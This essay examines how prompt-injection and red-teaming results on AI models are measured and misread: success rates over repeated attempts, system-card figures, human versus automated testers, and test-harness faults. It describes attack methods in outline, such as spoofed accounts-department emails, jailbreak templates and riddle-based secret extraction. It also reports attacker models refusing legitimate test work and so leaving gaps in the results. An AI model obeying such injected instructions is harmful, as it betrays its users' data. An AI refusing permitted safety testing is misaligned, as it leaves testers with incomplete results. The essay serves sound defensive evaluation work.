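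Part of that 83 percent may also come from mistakes by the judge, which grades 50 responses to each request. If the judge wrongly marked 1 percent of failures as successes, and the mistakes were independent, about 39 percent of the requests would count as successes even if the model never complied.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose a tester makes a large number *n* of independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent, because any higher rate would make it even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

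If 100 attempts to break a system all fail, the true success rate may be zero, but the 95 percent upper confidence bound on it is about 3 percent. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 tries succeeds at least once about 95 percent of the time. This follows from the definition of the bound, so it holds for a test of any size. After *n* failed attempts, the tester can't rule out that an attacker with *n* tries would succeed at least once about 95 percent of the time. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 100 tries has less than a 5 percent chance of success, the tester would need about 5,840 attempts, all of them failures.

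The bound also covers only attacks like those the tester sampled, because the calculation treats the *n* attempts as random draws from all the attacks that matter. Testers rarely have such a sample. Authority spoofing was the only technique in *LongPIBench* that usually worked against GPT-4o, and a test that left it out would have missed this weakness no matter how many emails the tester sent.

Changing the target has a similar effect. Anthropic's system card (a developer's published report on a model's safety) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes tests in which Shade, an adaptive attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan, attacked the model while it operated a computer through its screen. When the model used "extended thinking", in which it reasons at length before acting, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts per scenario. Shade succeeded in 28.6 percent of the scenarios when the same model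 ran in its standard mode.

The number of scenarios also limits what we can conclude from this zero. Every 200-attempt figure in the table is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic gives for its later tests of this kind. The zero would then rest on 2,800 attempts, and by the 3/*n* rule the success rate per attempt would be below about 0.1 percent. But we can learn little about one scenario from 200 attempts on another. With a sample of 14 scenarios, the exact 95 percent upper bound on the share that Shade could break is about 19 percent.

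### One average rate, many difficulties

The formula can also mislead when attacks do succeed, because it assumes that every try has the same chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the model's results on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which uses attacks that people wrote in a public arena. The attack success rate was 4.7 percent with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. The table compares these figures with two predictions.

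| Attempts | Reported | If every goal had a 4.7% chance per try | If 63% of goals had a 7.5% chance and the rest none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

Assuming a single common rate gives a fairly close prediction at ten attempts but a very poor one at a hundred. The split into two groups fits well, but it is only an illustration, with numbers chosen to match. The attempts may also have depended on each other. If ten attacks use the same trick and the model has learned to ignore it, all ten will probably fail.

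Even if the split is roughly right, the 37 percent of goals that a hundred attempts failed to achieve may still be achievable with more. If each attempt at these goals had a one in 10,000 chance of success, the reported figures would hardly change, but an attacker who made 10,000 attempts at each would achieve most of them.

For a given average, unequal difficulty always lowers the success rate within *k* tries, as long as the tries on each goal are independent. The attacker tends to reach the easy goals early, and further successes on them add nothing. Learning from failures has the opposite effect, because it makes later tries better than the first. In Anthropic's coding tests of Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, Shade succeeded 0.3 percent of the time with one attempt and 10 percent with 200. If every goal had the same 0.3 percent rate, the formula would predict about 45 percent with 200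 attempts, which is far too high even though Shade refines its attacks. A buyer who knows only the one-try rate therefore can't calculate the rate at 200 and needs a test that measured it.

### Repeated attempts in system cards

These figures are easy to mix up. VentureBeat presented 4.7, 33.6 and 63 percent as results from coding environments, although Anthropic's coding figures are the 0.3 and 10 percent above. A table in the same article has a row for success at one attempt in coding. It lists 4.7 percent for Opus 4.5, which comes from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark; 89 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5, from outside firms' tests before OpenAI patched the model; and 5 percent for OpenAI's older model o1, from a test for malicious code. The article warns that the developers' attempt counts and success criteria differ, but putting the figures in one row still encourages readers to compare them.

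Developers also differ in what they publish. According to VentureBeat's later comparison of documents from spring 2026, Anthropic reported prompt injection results for several different numbers of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score on known attacks in its card for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports both the rate per attempt and the number of broken scenarios. The table shows the results after 200 attempts per scenario, with extended thinking and no added safeguards. The last column uses the formula to calculate how many scenarios would break if every attempt had the same chance of success.

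| Test | Model | Successful attempts | Broken scenarios | Expected from one common rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Coding | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 24 |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 19 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 14 |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 14 |
| Computer use | Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 11 |
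| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |

In every row, fewer scenarios broke than would be expected if all scenarios had the same success rate. This is clearest in the last row, where about 15 of the 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same scenario. That scenario broke in roughly one attempt out of 13 and the others never did, so the average of 0.54 percent describes none of the 14. Someone selling a coding assistant built on Opus 5 could accurately quote 0.56 percent from the test, and a competitor could just as accurately quote 33 percent (13 of 40).

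The success rate per attempt and the number of broken scenarios can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added probes, which check a tool's output for planted instructions before the model acts on it, the success rate per attempt against Mythos 5 in coding fell from 0.45 to 0.41 percent, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The probes probably didn't create new weaknesses. A scenario counts as broken if just one of 200 attempts succeeds, so a few lucky attempts can change the count noticeably.

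The same card replaces the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which could no longer distinguish between recent Claude models because they scored so well on it. The new benchmark uses 1,130 attacks from a competition with 28 scenarios and reports results after 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The attack success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2 percent after one attempt and 2.0 percent after 15. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1 and 20.0 percent.

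Anthropic points out that a single attempt on Sol succeeded more often than fifteen on Opus 5. This compares different numbers of attempts, as Huang and colleagues did, but here the mismatch can't exaggerate Opus 5's advantage, because extra attempts can only raise the attackers' success rate. The comparison can't show how either model would fare against attacks written specially for it, because Gray Swan's selection favoured attacks that worked on several models.

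Later results depend on the test in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5, or about as well, on every prompt injection evaluation. The choice of test mattered more for the smaller Haiku 5.5. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it held up about as well as Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on one of Gray Swan's benchmarks.

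### What a report has to state

A reader can interpret a success rate only if the report gives the number of attempts per goal and defines an attempt. An attempt may be a new attack, the same attack sent again, or another response to the same text. In Anthropic's tests, the attacker had 10 attempts per scenario in the browser and 200 in coding, so the numbers of broken scenarios aren't comparable.

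The report should also state whether the target was reset before each attempt. Attempts aren't independent if an assistant still has yesterday's failed attack in its inbox, which may make today's more or less likely to succeed. The turns of a conversation also build on each other, so they aren't equivalent to the same number of separate attempts. VentureBeat cites a test by the firm Promptfoo in which the jailbreak success rate against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3 percent at baseline to 78.5 percent in conversations of several turns.

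The result also depends on what feedback the attacker received and from which system. Anthropic uses the attack tool Shade in both its coding and computer-use tests. In the coding tests for Opus 5, Shade had learned its attacks on earlier models, whereas in the computer-use tests it trained directly on the test cases. Anthropic calls its threat model deliberately permissive, partly because real attackers usually can't practise on the scenario they will face.

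The stopping rule has its largest effect on the success rate per attempt. Suppose a test has two goals and allows 100 attempts at each. Attacks on one goal work half the time, and attacks on the other never work. A tester who uses every attempt gets about 50 successes in 200 attempts, or 25 percent. A tester who moves on after the first success needs about two attempts for the easy goal and uses all 100 on the other, which gives one success in about 102 attempts, or about 1 percent. Both testers used the same attacks on the same system and achieved one of the two goals.

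Publishing the result of every attempt, in order, would let readers calculate whichever rate they need. Chouldechova and colleagues found that without such detailed records, mismatched rates often can't be corrected afterwards. The records they had weren't detailed enough, so they reran the Llama 2 experiments themselves.

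## What human testers find and what they miss

The company with the email assistant could also hire people to attack it. A good tester might notice that the assistant trusts anything that looks like a message from the accounts department and make good progress by exploiting that, but could just as easily spend the time on something else. Luck and skill matter a lot, but so do choices the company makes before testing starts: whom it recruits, what it tells them, how long they have, what it pays for and what they must write down.

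Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 published red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions. Four concern the text itself: how narrow a risk it names, how long it is, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. The other nine concern the exercise: the testers' expertise, the system they attack, the rules of conduct, the testers' role (attacking, judging or both), the evaluation method, the format of the results, limits on time or queries, whether everyone works at the same time, and incentives.

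### How the set-up steers the testers

Organisers have recruited security professionals, medical experts, members of the public and crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay. Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, recruited people with experience of harmful stereotypes to look for them in a chatbot's answers. They can probably recognise a subtle insult that a security engineer would miss, but their experience wouldn't help them steal a payroll file. A professional hacker testing the email assistant would know how to hide an instruction in an attachment. But one of the company's accountants would know what a routine request for payroll data looks like, so a team made up only of hackers could miss attacks that sound routine. Among the human exercises whose size the review lists, most had fewer than 100 testers, so a few people's habits can shape the results.

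Instructions influence what testers try. In a 2022 exercise, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to make an assistant "behave badly" and suggested some topics, such as asking how to rob a bank. Suggestions help testers who are unsure where to begin, but they also make it likely that many testers will try the same things. In an exercise for security professionals, Gray Swan suggested prioritising severe weaknesses and told testers to record whether destructive actions were feasible without carrying them out. That is sensible, but a tester who stops just before deleting files can't be sure that nothing would have prevented the deletion.

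Testers had between 30 minutes and two weeks. Half an hour is enough to try some well-known tricks, but probably not to learn how a particular assistant handles invoices. Some exercises also restrict the attack itself. Meta limited testers' messages to 30 words in a 2021 exercise, which would rule out most fake invoices. Another exercise gave no points for attacks that took more than a set number of conversational turns, so testers had no reason to look for weaknesses that appear only in long conversations.

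Payment affects when testers stop looking for weaknesses. KAIST paid its participants $38, and the Gray Swan exercise paid $2,000 for ten hours. A flat fee is the same for one weakness as for five, so a tester who finds one early has little financial reason to look for another.

Prizes can keep testers working, but they also influence what testers work on. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran in March and April 2025. (Its attacks became the Agent Red Teaming benchmark that Anthropic used for Opus 4.5.) Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes, which rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed and being the first to break a model. A participant with a working trick could therefore earn more by trying it on the rest of the 44 scenarios.

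Many of the successful attacks were close copies of each other. One template, with a blank space for the harmful request, worked on 58 percent of the target behaviours with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 percent with Llama 3.3 70B. Developers benefit from knowing that a single template works so widely, but a tester who reports 25 successes that all use it has shown them only one weakness.

Finally, testers tend to write down only the attacks that worked. If the company's testers hand in only twelve successful emails, the company has proof of some weaknesses, but it can't tell whether the testers tried to steal the payroll file three times or three hundred, or whether anyone tried planting instructions in a calendar invitation. Published reports often leave out even more. Feffer and colleagues found that some mention red-teaming without describing the instructions given to testers, and they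 note that organisers of in-person events may have explained things aloud that the reports left out.

### The same exercise with 45 sets of instructions

To measure how much the instructions matter, Feffer and colleagues ran a simulation in which language models replaced the human testers. They started with instructions from five real exercises, by Anthropic, Meta, KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A model rewrote each one for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest added the example of instructions for making the poison ricin.

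An attacking model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set. These failed when sent unchanged, so the team improved them with PAIR, an established method in which a model revises an attack after seeing the target's reply. Across five target models, this came to 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated each response from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

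| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail about the harm | broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
| Length | short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | with 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | with 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four features had a statistically significant effect. The evidence was strongest for length and by far the weakest for definitions (p = 0.042). The researchers suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and long ones give it material to work with, while medium-length ones restrict it without helping much. Short instructions did better than long ones after adjustment for the other factors, which reverses their order in the table.

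The effect of more detailed instructions depended on the type of harm. As the instructions became narrower, the success rate fell from 19.2 to 15.3 percent for harm to autonomy and from 14.6 to 12.5 percent for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7 to 16.0 percent, then rose to 22.7. The difference between broad and narrow instructions was largest for physical harm on GLM-5.2, one of the better-guarded targets, where broad instructions succeeded 13.9 percent of the time and the narrowest 5.3 percent. According to the researchers, a request about ricin triggers a refusal, while vaguer requests get through.

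That is plausible, but each of the narrowest versions used only one example: ricin for physical harm, self-harm with a knife for psychological harm, and copying out a long passage from a novel for autonomy. The last is an odd example of lost autonomy. Other examples might have produced quite a different pattern, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being specific from the effect of the particular harm.

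The findings on examples and definitions are weaker still, because the team didn't add or remove either one. It compared the originals that already had them with those that didn't, and there were only five in total. Two had examples and two had definitions; the UK AI Security Institute's had both. Meta's was the only one with definitions and no examples, but it also had the 30-word limit and told testers to avoid swear words. Either rule could have weakened the attacks. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the originals may explain part of these results.

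The researchers estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm multiplies the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. Starting from a success rate of 17 percent, the first would raise the rate to about 20 percent and the second to about 21 percent. The kind of harm therefore matters nearly as much as the model, which makes it harder to compare models across exercises with different instructions. But most of the variation in results remains unexplained. By the researchers' measure, the four features in the table account for about 6 percent of it, and adding the target model, the kind of harm and the original text raises this to about 10 percent.

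The success rates are also hard to interpret. The attacker wrote different requests under each set of instructions, so a higher rate may reflect milder requests rather than better attacks. One model judged every response, and the researchers note that a different judge might have given completely different rates.

The study's biggest limitation is that the attackers were language models following instructions written for people. A crowdworker might get bored with long instructions or misread a definition, and a professional might ignore both and work as usual. The team repeated the experiment with an unnamed commercial model, once as the attacker and once as a target, and found the same patterns, so they don't depend on one small attacking model. Whether they hold for people is unknown. The study gives good reason to publish the instructions along with the results, since the results of two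 exercises on the same system can differ by several percentage points for reasons unrelated to its security.

### Comparing people with automated tools

The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks comes from Dreadnode, a security firm that builds automated attack tools. On its website Crucible, users try to get a secret out of a protected AI system, either by typing into a chat window or by writing a program that sends the messages. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges over 400 days. They counted each user's work on each challenge as one case, and found that users who relied on typing solved the challenge in 47.6 percent of cases, compared with 69.5 percent for those who used any automation.

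The automated attacks also depended on people. In 187 of the 347 automated cases, which were hybrids, the same person also attacked by hand. In the rest, which were purely automated, a person still wrote or adapted the program. The hybrids succeeded 63.1 percent of the time and the purely automated cases 76.9 percent. People who can write or adapt such a program are probably better at attacking AI systems anyway, and they have already shown that they are willing to put in some effort. Nobody assigned users to a method, so the analysis can't separate the benefit of the program from the ability of its author.

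The choice of challenges is easier to check, because Mulla and colleagues list the results for each one. Automated cases did better in 25 of the 30. Reweighting the manual success rates to match the mix of challenges that automated users chose gives an overall manual rate of about 48 percent, almost exactly the same as before. So the gap doesn't come from automated users picking easier challenges.

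The number of attempts is a more serious problem. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 8.0 attempts per manual session and 472.5 per automated one. The second figure can't be right for the whole dataset, since 868 automated sessions with that average would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total. If the manual average is correct, the automated sessions averaged at most about 72 attempts, which is still nine times as many. About 2 percent of all attempts in the dataset succeeded. If every attempt had that chance, 8 attempts would solve a challenge about 15 percent of the time and 72 attempts about 76 percent, even if the attacks were equally good.

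The labelling further weakens the comparison between manual and automated sessions. The researchers had to work out from the records which sessions were automated. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then trained a classifier on these labels. The classifier relied most heavily on the number of requests. Someone who tried three messages and lost interest therefore counted as a manual failure, while someone who typed a great many messages by hand could be counted as automated, so the study partly compares people who kept going with people who gave up.

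Successful manual users took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for successful automated users. (The paper describes manual users as 5.2 times as fast, but these medians give a ratio of nearly eight.) As Mulla and colleagues point out, people seldom write a program for a challenge they can solve in two minutes, so the quick challenges are mostly solved by hand.

Two of the recorded attacks illustrate what each approach is good at. In one challenge, the model had to protect a secret string of characters beginning with "g". A user asked it to make up a riddle about such a string and write down only the answer, and the model revealed the secret on his twelfth attempt. In another, the model had to protect a database table called "concessions". A program kept trying variations for longer than most people would have, until on attempt 614 it replaced "concessions" with "confessions", and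 the model printed the table's contents along with a statement that it couldn't do so.

In the study by Nasr and colleagues, however, the human crowd did better than the automated search. But the crowd had hundreds of members, whereas the Crucible analysis mostly compares individuals who worked alone.

The 2025 agent competition can be useful as evidence of what a crowd can do, but it included no automated attacker for comparison. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Participants got every model to commit every type of violation the organisers had chosen. Attacks through outside data succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions and direct requests in 5.7 percent, but a participant could make several attempts per session. Only about 3.4 percent of all attempts succeeded, so an automated tool's success rate per attempt would look unfairly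 low next to the published session rates.

Practice also affects the results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that OpenAI's o3 model joined the competition late, which may have raised the success rate of attacks against it. By then, participants had presumably learned which tricks worked. Practice could also distort comparisons between competitions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan ran a public indirect prompt injection contest repeatedly between late 2025 and August 2026. If the success rate rises from one round to the next, the models may have become more vulnerable, or the same people may have returned with better attacks.

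A fair comparison of human testers and automated tools would assign the method at random and give both sides the same scenarios and budget. Someone would also have to decide whether the budget limits attempts, time or money, because that choice could change the result. With 20 attempts each, a thoughtful person might well beat a program. With eight hours each, the program could make thousands of attempts. With $2,000 each, the result would depend on what the tester charges and how much the models cost to run.

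### AI agents as testers

Newer tools automate some of the tester's decisions as well. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a Dreadnode system in which a person states a goal in ordinary language and an AI agent carries out the test. The agent selects from more than 45 attack methods and over 450 ways of disguising a request, such as translating it or putting it in code. It then writes and runs the attack program, has a model score the replies and prepares a report.

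In a demonstration, the agent attacked Llama Scout, a Meta model from April 2025, with 68 harmful goals. It carried out 674 attacks in about three hours without anyone having to write code. The paper reports a success rate of about 85 percent, but its own table of outcomes lists 401 jailbreaks, 20 partial successes and 253 refusals, which is a success rate of 62.5 percent even if partial successes count. The difference is 152 attacks, the same as the number of findings that the paper rates "low" in severity. The headline rate seems to include 152 attacks that the table counts as refusals. A single model both wrote the attacks and judged the replies.

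The agent saved labour, but the demonstration doesn't show that it chose good attacks. Dheekonda and colleagues say they haven't compared its choices with those of expert testers. In an interview for Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda said that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and new kinds of attack with little history to learn from. Those are large gaps for a company whose assistant reads email from strangers, since the accounts-department trick is social engineering that depends on context.

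Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the agent also sometimes refuses to put together a legitimate test because the model behind it classifies the tester's goal as harmful. Models with strong safety training decline to write attacks on sensitive subjects such as self-harm or chemical and biological weapons, so the team used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI to write the attacks on Llama Scout. In Feffer and colleagues' simulation, the attacking model also refused to write attacks when it reasoned first, so they turned its reasoning off.

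If the agent refuses to test for self-harm, the report will contain no findings on it, and a reader may conclude that the target handles the subject well. Agents also tend to refuse to test the most dangerous subjects, because safety training covers those most thoroughly. A tester can switch to a more willing model, but that model may be a weaker attacker. Reports from such tools should therefore list the tests that the agent refused to run.

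### What can human red-teaming show?

Feffer and a different group of colleagues had already questioned the value of red-teaming in a 2024 paper, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* "Security theater" means visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. Their main complaint was that the practice was vaguely defined, since exercises called red-teaming differed in their purpose, the system they examined, the people and resources involved, and what anyone did with the results. They accepted that red-teaming can be valuable, but thought that presenting it as an answer to every risk of generative AI comes close to security theater.

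Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge such doubts and reply from their experience at Microsoft. They consider human judgement essential because deciding whether an answer is dangerous can require medical or cultural knowledge, or a sense of how a person in distress would take it. Automated tools help them cover more ground, but people must decide what to look for. They say that securing an AI system is never finished, and they do not claim that their work proves a product safe. They consider it more realistic to aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth.

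The two sides therefore disagree less than the word "theater" suggests. Both accept that testers find real problems, and neither thinks an exercise can certify safety. They still disagree about how much an outsider should believe claims about testing. Microsoft's cases are good evidence that its testers found important weaknesses, but the company selected the cases and can't say how many weaknesses the testers missed. A customer who reads only that a product "underwent red-teaming" knows almost nothing about who did it or what they tried, which is the situation the critics had in mind.

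An exercise that finds nothing is the hardest result to interpret. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues warns that such a result doesn't establish that the risk is low. The testers may have lacked skill or time, or they may have been told to look for other problems. According to a 2026 study by Feffer and colleagues, an exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions didn't cover.

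Readers need to know how the testers searched to judge what a clean result shows. If ten professional hackers who know how the email assistant works each spend two days trying to get payroll data out of it and fail, the company has some reason to think that attackers of similar skill would struggle to do the same. But it has learned very little about whether a stranger's email could make the assistant delete files, because nobody tested that.

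## Faults in the setup of the test

A test can also find nothing because it never attacked the system properly. Suppose the company replays its 1,000 emails after an update, and the harness reports 0 successful attacks and no errors. The update may have fixed the assistant, but the harness could report the same result if the mock inbox lost the emails or the assistant lost its connection to the company's files. Software usually raises an error when an operation fails, but an email delivered to the wrong mock inbox counts as a successful delivery, so it may not raise one.

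Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe many faults in how tests are set up. They tried out ten existing tools for unattended security tests and built their own test platform, Inspectra, in which AI agents plan and carry out the work. Their examples, drawn from the trials and from Inspectra, show how easily a test can go wrong without anyone noticing, but they didn't measure how often each fault occurs.

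### Payloads that never arrive

An email passes through several steps before the model sees it. The test harness puts it in the mock inbox, the assistant lists recent messages and opens some of them, and other software converts each message to plain text, perhaps cutting it off at a maximum length. If the malicious line is at the bottom of a long email, the model may never receive it.

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 emails never reach the model and 330 of the rest succeed. The harness reports 33 percent, but the success rate among emails that reached the model is 55 percent. If the real product also cuts off long emails, a real attacker faces the same obstacle and 33 percent is a fair result. If only the mock inbox cuts them off, the test makes the assistant look more secure than it is. A tester can check delivery by placing a unique, harmless code next to each malicious instruction, then searching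 the record of the model's input for that code.

Sometimes a test has no payload to deliver because the model that writes the attacks refuses to write one. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) includes instructions for a scoring model to give such refusals a 1 or 2, the lowest scores available. Those scores make sense for improving the attacker, since a refusal is useless as an attack. But a tester who used them to measure security would count the attacker's refusal as resistance by the target.

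Midway through a project by Noumi and colleagues, the model that wrote their attacks began refusing requests it had accepted the week before. The model's provider had changed its safety filter, while the team's own code had stayed the same. The team recommends starting every round of testing with a fixed set of familiar requests, so that the tester notices such a change before mistaking it for an improvement in the target.

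### Broken tools and lost sessions

A broken tool can make an attack fail even when the assistant follows the malicious instruction. For example, if the mock email tool rejects attachments, the assistant may read an instruction to leak a payroll file, open the file, try to send it and get an error. A judge that checks only whether the file was sent will record a failed attack.

*Render Before Reading* (2026), a paper on visual rendering as a defence, explains that AgentDojo's security check counts an attack as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal with the right details. A transfer to the wrong account is therefore a failed attack, even if the agent was trying to obey. This criterion is reasonable when the tools work, but if a tool is broken, every attack that needs it will fail, even when the model tries to carry it out. The tester can check for a broken tool in a minute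 by asking the assistant, as its user, to send a harmless file to a test address.

Published tests seldom show how many failures have causes like these. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that use websites, gives a breakdown. For one agent, Agent-E, 149 attacks failed: the agent refused 111, 12 were blocked, 3 timed out and 23 were invalid runs. The timeouts and invalid runs make up about one failure in six, and they provide little evidence of whether the agent would have resisted.

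A lost login can spoil much of a test. Noumi and colleagues describe it as the most common surprise for newcomers to automated scanning. Their example is OWASP ZAP, a free program that explores a website to look for weaknesses. Its designers expected a person to log in and hand the session over to it. Without that person, the tester has to configure several settings that depend on each other, and one mismatch can leave the scanner logged out while its traffic still looks normal. The scan finishes successfully, but its map of the site contains none of the pages behind the login.

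The email test could fail in the same way if the harness's login expired after 400 of the 1,000 emails. The other 600 attempts would each return a sign-in page, which contains no payroll data, so the judge would record 600 failed attacks. If a third of the attacks worked before the login expired, the harness would report a success rate of about 13 percent instead of 33 percent.

Noumi and colleagues used a separate program to operate a browser, log in and pass the addresses it found to the scanning tool. This doesn't work if the login also requires, for example, a code sent to a phone, so they advise testers to state which login methods a test supports. A tester can also regularly request something that only a logged-in user can see, and stop the test if it doesn't appear.

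### Testing a different system

Even if the test itself works, the tested system may differ from the one people use. A single setting can change the result a lot, as extended thinking did when Shade attacked Opus 4.5. A company that tested the model with extended thinking and then turned that setting off to save money would be relying on a result for a different system.

The model can also change between the test and the launch without the company changing it, because providers often offer a model under a general name that points to the current version. Noumi and colleagues recommend choosing a specific dated version. They also warn that moving part of a system to a cheaper model can change which tasks the system will carry out, as well as how well it performs them. Updates to the harness also cause trouble. Noumi and colleagues gave PyRIT, Microsoft's free toolkit for attacking AI systems,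 the worst possible rating for maintenance because the interfaces that store and score its results change between minor releases.

An assistant can look safer or less safe than it is when the test account's permissions differ from those of real users. If the test account has no access to the payroll folder, no email can trick the assistant into leaking the payroll file. If the tester uses an administrator's account, attacks may succeed that would fail for every ordinary employee.

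A test can also mislead when its safeguards differ from those in the released product. Anthropic runs some tests of its models' hacking ability without the filters and monitoring it adds to its released products, because it wants to know what the underlying model can do. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but the result doesn't describe the product. The opposite problem occurs when a company tests its assistant with a strict filter and later turns the filter off because it blocks too many genuine invoices.

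### Results that go missing

Inspectra divides its work among several agents, each of which should write its findings to a file. Noumi and colleagues found that an agent occasionally finished, apparently successfully, without writing the file. Unless something checks for the missing file, the next stage skips an entire class of weaknesses, and the outcome looks the same as if the agent had searched and found nothing. The team added ordinary code that detects the missing file and creates an empty record with an explanation. This doesn't recover the lost findings, but readers can see that they are missing.

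Time limits can leave similar gaps. One of the team's scans, which normally took less than an hour, ran for six because one of its tools had no stopping condition. A time limit prevents this, but it also ends some searches early. If the final report presents an unfinished search as complete, the untested part appears to have no weaknesses. The researchers therefore label every class of weakness that the limit affected.

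An agent can also lose evidence that it has already collected. In one scan, the final report contradicted the agent's earlier findings and described files that the agent had never opened, although nothing had crashed. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the early evidence no longer fitted. In the researchers' illustration, the model has room for 200,000 tokens, its permanent instructions take up 12,000, and each phase of the test adds 28,000:

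(200,000 − 12,000) / 28,000 ≈ 6.7

The agent starts to lose the first phase's evidence during the seventh phase. If each phase instead saves its evidence to a file and passes on a 1,500-token summary, the agent has room for about 125 summaries.

### Attacks written for a generic chatbot

A harness that writes its own attacks needs a description of its target. According to Noumi and colleagues, most harnesses let the tester give only a very limited one, typically a short statement of the objective. For the email assistant, this might be "Get the assistant to reveal confidential data." That line contains none of the company's details, so an attacking model will probably produce attacks that would suit almost any chatbot. These may all fail where a fake message from the accounts department would work.

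The claim about "most harnesses" rests on limited evidence, since only two of the ten tools in the trials, PyRIT and Promptfoo, were made for attacking AI systems. The consequence is still plausible, because attacks in earlier studies did much better when they fitted the target. The researchers suggest first gathering information about the target and using it to give the attacking model a suitable role. They then suggest telling the attacking model what the target has refused and what it has partly conceded. In their experience, testers have to build this themselves.

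### Security that comes from not working

An agent that abandons every task also resists every injection, so a test needs to separately measure useful work under attack, which is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's real task. The tester should also measure how often the agent completes the same tasks without an attack, because a low share under attack could mean that the tasks are too hard for it.

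He and colleagues report both security and task completion for the defences they compared. Their own method trains an agent to check, before each action, whether that action serves the user's request. PromptGuard, a detector, discards any email or document it flags, along with any data the agent needed from it. Help Net Security reports that under one attack on the small model Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than the trained agent resisted. A comparison of attack success rates alone would therefore have favoured PromptGuard, but the agent using it completed only 16.19 percent of the users' tasks, compared with 58.10 percent for the trained agent.

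The trained agent also completed 64.95 percent of tasks when there was no attack, slightly more than the original model's 61.86 percent, so it hadn't become secure by giving up. Training doesn't always avoid this problem, because agents can learn to quit whenever the data looks suspicious. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a company could then send one suspicious email every morning to stop its assistant from summarising anything, and a test that counts only hijackings would record this as a success for the defence.

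A model can also look secure because it lacks ability. *AgentDojo* (2024), the paper that introduced the test framework of the same name, found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injection. Some much more capable models, such as Opus 5, now resist injections well, but the finding is still a reason to doubt a weak model's good score.

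A failed attack is harder to interpret when the agent hesitates. In *Render Before Reading*, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with the default instructions, but in the records the agent often put off financial actions when the request lacked details. Telling the agent that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification made this less common. Asking a question can be a safeguard if the user would notice something odd and say no. But a test with nobody to answer can't show whether the user would have stopped or approved the payment.

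### Testing the model and testing the whole system

Many injection tests connect a model to simulated tools and examine what it writes and does. They usually leave out much of the deployed system, including the rules about who may use it, the computer it runs commands on, its network connections and its stored passwords. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes what the company's red team found in these parts of the system over six months of testing agents.

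The most common failure was a lack of access control. Several agents held the login details of individual employees but took requests from any authorised user of the internal network. If the email assistant worked like this, a colleague could ask it for the payroll file. A test of the model's replies would miss the fault, because the assistant would be helping a user.

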